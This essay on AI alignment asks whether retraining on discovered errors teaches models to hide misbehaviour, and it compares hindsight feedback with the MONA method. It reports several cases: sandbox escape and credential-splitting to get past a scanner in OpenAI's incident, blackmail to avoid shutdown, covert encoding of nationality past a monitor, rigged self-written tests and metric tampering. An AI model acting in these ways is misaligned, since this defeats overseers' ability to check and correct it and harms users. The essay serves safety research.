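Christiano has also explained how retraining on discovered errors could go wrong. He was commenting on an essay in which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI systems are unlikely to take over the world by out-planning people. In his example, a business trains an AI to write software and rewards it based on results from the first hour after release, such as how much computing power the program uses and what customers say. This rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides faults, fakes the usage figures or deletes complaints.

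The business may discover the tampering much later, perhaps because customers give a different account when asked directly, or because fewer of them return. It then labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. Christiano points out that the AI could learn not to tamper with the measurements, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later catch. In the second case, the AI has a reason to care about events far in the future, although the business wanted only working code.

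Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general rule. Selection alone could produce it. Suppose training could produce many different models, of which 95% care only about the short term and tamper carelessly, while 5% have long-term goals and avoid any tampering that people would catch. If each round of discovery eliminates 90% of the careless models and none of the careful ones, the careful share rises from 5% to 34% after one round and 84% after two. Christiano estimated a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques, but called this a wild guess.

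In *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra (2022) applies the same reasoning to a more capable system. Cotra imagines a company that trains a powerful model called Alex on human ratings across many tasks. Alex knows it is in training and understands its raters' blind spots. If the company later catches Alex lying, it can replace the original reward with a large negative one.

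Cotra expects this to make Alex pursue the reward that remains on record after the company finishes its revisions. Alex's best strategy would be to avoid any misconduct that people could plausibly discover and punish later, and continue the rest. Punishing an early attempt to seize control would therefore "select for patience". Even a model that cared about something other than reward would have reason to behave this way, because developers are more likely to keep and copy a model whose final rewards are high.

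In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra also considers whether better-informed raters would help. A model might talk to third-graders while sixth-graders rate its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders rate it, and so on. This would stop some deception. But the series has to end with the best-informed raters the company can find, and the model could act as if those people were always judging it, while still telling them falsehoods they believed. Similarly, a shopper who has unpacked the television knows more than one who has only read the chat, but can still miss errors about anything the label doesn't mention.

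In Cotra's deliberately simple scenario, the company takes only obvious precautions, and Alex can do scientific research on its own. Cotra expects these precautions to fix most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or an AI that erratically deletes a company's code. False claims about televisions are probably everyday problems too. Concealment becomes more of a worry as the model better understands how people will check its work.

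### What the developer sees after retraining

Retraining can leave a model with mostly undiscoverable errors even if the model never learns to hide anything. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors a day, and people can discover 80 of them. Retraining removes 90% of the discoverable errors, or 72, and has no effect on the other 20. The total falls to 28, so users are much better off, but undiscoverable errors now make up 71% of the errors, up from 20%.

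The result is worse if some of the removed errors reappear in a form that people can't discover. For example, the store's chatbot might stop claiming that a set is 8K and start claiming that it will last longer than its rivals. The table shows how the outcome depends on the share of the 72 removed errors that come back this way.

| Removed errors that reappear in hidden form | Discoverable errors | Hidden errors | Total | Hidden share |
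|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| None | 8 | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| A quarter | 8 | 38 | 46 | 83% |
| Half | 8 | 56 | 64 | 88% |
| All | 8 | 92 | 100 | 92% |

After retraining, the developer can find eight errors in every case. Someone who counted only those errors would report a 90% improvement, but the real improvement could be anywhere from zero to 72%.

Hidden errors may also do more harm, because nobody corrects them. Let $h$ be the share of removed errors that reappear in hidden form, and suppose a hidden error does $c$ times as much harm as a discoverable one. Retraining then does more harm than good whenever

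$$h \times c > 1.$$

If a quarter of the errors reappear in hidden form, hidden errors would have to be more than four times as harmful as visible ones for retraining to backfire. That seems unlikely for televisions but quite possible for medicines, because a patient can stop taking a drug after noticing a bad reaction but will continue if the harm goes unnoticed.

Before and after retraining, a developer could estimate $h$ by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of answers, including answers nobody had complained about. The developer would have to keep the results out of training, or the model might adapt to the experts too. Christiano thinks careful experiments could probably show whether models really refrain from tampering or have only fitted the tests. But the estimate would leave out any errors the experts missed.

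### Would the hidden errors stay hidden?

In a reply to Christiano that appears in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman argued that the scenario requires people to ignore the danger Christiano describes. They might ignore it if everything seemed to be going well, but the AI would then have to hide its tampering almost infallibly. Edelman thought this would be very difficult even for a superhuman AI, and expected people to notice some of the damage and become alarmed.

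He is surely right that some hidden errors would surface. If a model made 1,000 of them and each had a 1% chance of surfacing, ten would surface on average, and the chance that none did would be less than one in 10,000. The disagreement is mainly about what people would do after discovering them.

Another commenter, Leo Gao, expected developers to treat the symptom. In Gao's story, AI systems do something like shoddy accounting, and developers find that the usual training stops this behavior. Some people object that the systems have only learned to appear honest, but few listen. Later failures don't change many minds, because everyone knows that the training is imperfect and still improving. At each point, a business gains more by making the current problem go away than by investigating its cause. Gao compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

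Edelman also argued that polluters can ignore climate change because almost all the harm from their emissions falls on other people, whereas a company that uses a misaligned AI runs serious risks itself. Such a company seems more like one that employs a dishonest accountant or takes shortcuts in its engineering, and companies do spend money to avoid those risks.

Gao answered that the greatest harm would fall on society. Christiano agreed with part of Edelman's argument. He thought dangerous tampering would almost certainly hurt profits to some extent, and he doubted that AI would be very good at tampering until someone had trained it to be. But any problem common enough to hurt profits is also common enough for a developer to train away quickly. If the cause had no easy fix, he expected strong pressure to take "the overfitting route", and he expected that the least cautious organisations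 would tend to get ahead.

Edelman's point about costs applies best when the buyer both suffers from the error and can recognise it. A law firm that files an invented precedent suffers directly, but a store whose chatbot sells the wrong television may not, since much of the harm falls on its customers. Christiano did not consider disaster likely either. He was willing to accept a 75% chance that the problem would not materialise, and found 90% plausible but 99% hard to defend.

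Good results after retraining won't necessarily settle the argument. Researchers might train out one kind of misbehaviour after another until they found no more. Cotra notes that optimists would expect this pattern if the training had worked, and that pessimists would expect it if models had learned to anticipate the tests. If both sides predicted the result equally well, it gives neither a reason to change its mind.

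### Honesty as a habit

Correcting a model might also make it honest in cases the developer can't check. Adults teach children not to steal while they are still bad at getting away with it, and most grow up with a general aversion to theft and don't steal even when nobody would know. Similarly, if a model's attempts to deceive people early in training are clumsy and each one is penalized, the model might learn to avoid deception altogether.

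Cotra gives two reasons to doubt this argument. First, a model could pick up many other habits that happened to accompany high rewards early on, such as curiosity, and even a real aversion to deception might not survive if deception kept getting higher rewards. Second, a modern model isn't much like a child when this training begins. It has already been trained on a great deal of text, including papers about how developers train models, so it might start pursuing reward almost immediately.

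Under the formula for idealised RLHF, a model's initial tendency to be honest can outweigh a small reward advantage for deception, but not a large one. Suppose a model starts out nine times as likely to give an honest answer as a deceptive one. If the deceptive answer's higher reward multiplies its odds by 2.7, the trained model will still be honest 77% of the time. If it multiplies those odds by 20, the figure falls to 31%. Cotra similarly allows that a model might end up honest if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but expects the gap to be larger because people have so many blind spots.

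Later discovery can therefore help even if it leaves some lies profitable. If it narrows the gap in average reward between honesty and deception, a model's existing tendency towards honesty may be enough to keep it honest. This requires the model to treat the lies people catch and the lies they miss as the same sort of thing. A model that can tell them apart can be honest about televisions' labels but dishonest about how long the sets will last.

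There is some evidence that honesty carries over from one task to another, though not very far. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, learning not to mislead shoppers slightly improved a model's scores on general tests of truthfulness.

### What models learn from known failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company learned from failures its tests had missed. It had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier isolating it from the outside world, then posted the results to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login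 credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

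This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures, and because it changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, we can't tell how much the model itself improved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That shows better detection, but it isn't evidence that the model had become less inclined to misbehave.

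The failures were also unusually easy to recognise. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was splitting the credential to get past the scanner. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that misaligned behaviour in general has been easy to recognise so far, because models have written down their bad reasons and researchers have been able to bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios.

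Hubinger is confident that developers can train away problems they can easily detect. But he expects later models to hide their motives better, and sees signs that models are already getting better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well only to get through training, rewarding good results does not push its goals to change, because its results are already good.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested more directly what models learn from corrections. In earlier experiments with fictional dilemmas, AI models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the researchers tried several ways of training this out of older Claude models. On one test, training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the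 behaviour, the rate fell to 3%.

They then tried training on material that looked quite different from the test, with an AI giving thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The advice also improved the model's results in a separate automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test raised the test score without a matching improvement in audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did.

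The narrow improvement doesn't prove concealment. A model that has learned not to blackmail engineers in a certain kind of story may simply have learned nothing about other situations. Either way, a developer who looked only at the original test would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. Because the study concerned blackmail and similar misconduct, it is only indirect evidence about false answers. If the pattern carries over, penalising a chatbot for false claims about televisions might do little to correct its claims about dishwashers, unless the training also taught it why the claims were wrong.

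What a model learns from a correction can also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values their developer intended them to have, before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

A developer hoping to catch more lies might use *lie detectors*, programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is lying, to help decide which answers to reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that this can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The detector responded strongly to whether a statement was true, but it also relied partly on superficial cues. The researchers wrote an answer by hand that exploited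 this weakness, although they examined only one example in detail. A model trained to satisfy the detector might find such weaknesses too.

### Rewarding results or reasoning

Every correction in this section so far depends on *outcome-based feedback*, in which someone finds out what an action led to and rewards it accordingly. *Process-based feedback* rewards the reasoning and steps behind an action, as someone judges them in advance. In Christiano's example of the AI that writes software, a business using process-based feedback would judge the work by reading the code and asking the AI to explain its decisions. It would not reward the AI for the usage figures or the absence of complaints, so the AI would gain nothing by faking them.

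Process-based feedback gives up useful evidence, since running a program is an extremely good way to find out whether it works. Christiano notes that this evidence matters more the further the programmer's skill exceeds the judge's. A business that refused to use it might fall behind its competitors. Even so, Cold Takes includes a version of the idea in Cotra's list of measures that might help more than punishing discovered misconduct. Evaluators would mainly reward following honest procedures, whether or not the results were good.

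Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned process-based feedback into a training method for systems that take several steps to finish a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, training tries to maximise

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The system can therefore learn to take a step that looks unimpressive now because it makes high rewards easier to get later. Sometimes that is good planning, and sometimes it is sabotage of a later check.

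MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training tries to maximise only

$$r^I_i+r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing the consequences. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, the system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards.

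### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another when its program passed them. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs.

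Suppose writing thorough tests and writing easy tests both earn a reward of 0.9, and the model's program then earns 0.5 for passing half of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours the easy tests, which total 1.9 against 1.4 for the thorough ones. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't push the model towards either kind of test, and the model keeps whatever habit it started with.

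In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary mentioned a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the summary mentioned very little income to spare. The monitor rarely flagged the summaries, and the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality.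 With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still used nationality covertly, without mentioning it. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. This is a warning about relying on habits, because the model's good habit survived but affected only what it said, not what information it used.

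The third experiment used a simple game in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so it could score with both. MONA prevented this. Intermediate planning horizons made the agent better at the task but more likely to cheat. The agent was less reliable when the overseer's foresight was less accurate, but even when that foresight was very noisy, some horizon gave good performance without cheating.

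These experiments show that the method can work, but they were small and artificial. The two with language models had only two steps each, and the researchers had told the programming model to write bad code so that training would have something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it sacrifices good strategies that overseers can't understand and they think better monitoring is enough for now. They would make an exception where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They compare training against a weak monitor in such cases to using a weak antibiotic and breeding resistant bacteria.

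### Why MONA and hindsight training disagree

The hindsight training of Liang and colleagues and the MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues are both meant to stop a system from influencing the evidence people use to judge it, but they treat consequences in opposite ways. Liang and colleagues show raters a simulated consequence because an answer can distort what raters expect. Farquhar and colleagues keep consequences away from the overseer because a system can learn to manipulate those consequences.

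For the television, hindsight is clearly the better choice. The chatbot misleads the shopper in a single answer, and it can't change the label on the box. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this kind of problem. A system trained with MONA still gains by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well, which is what the chatbot did to the shopper.

An AI that writes its own tests, by contrast, can affect the result that people will later look at. If it rigs the tests, showing raters that every test passed would make them more likely to reward the cheating. The same applies to an AI that can edit logs, filter customers' complaints or choose which figures to report. In these cases, someone who judges each step before the AI takes it has better evidence than someone who sees only how things appeared to turn out.

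Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of hindsight feedback in the loan experiment. They had a separate, unchanging model make the loan decision from each summary, then judged the summary by that decision's score. The cheating came back, because the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the other model's decisions. They cite this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback.

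The result doesn't count against hindsight training in the television shop. The loan scores rewarded decisions that used nationality, which the system was supposed to ignore, so seeing the outcome gave the evaluator the wrong standard. A shopper who learns that the television isn't 8K is judging the sale by something the shopper cares about. Hindsight is most useful when the outcome measures what people want and the system can't interfere with the measurement. It becomes risky when either condition fails, and both are more likely to fail as systems take on longer tasks and get more tools.

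Most proposals fall between the two methods. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways for an overseer to judge a step. The safest is for the overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves. At the other end of the ranking, the overseer watches the real outcome, which is no different from ordinary training. Simulated outcomes rank in between. If the AI itself acts in the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, because the AI can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

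An overseer who asks a more capable forecaster for help may also reward a summary without knowing why it was forecast to score well. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might correctly forecast a high score because they noticed the nationality hidden in the summary.

Outcomes can still inform process-based feedback if they come from a source the system can't influence. For example, a physiotherapist could judge advice about the back exercise by the results of a trial. The chatbot then gains nothing by discouraging its users from reporting pain, because their reports don't determine its reward. But a persuasive answer could still mislead the physiotherapist.
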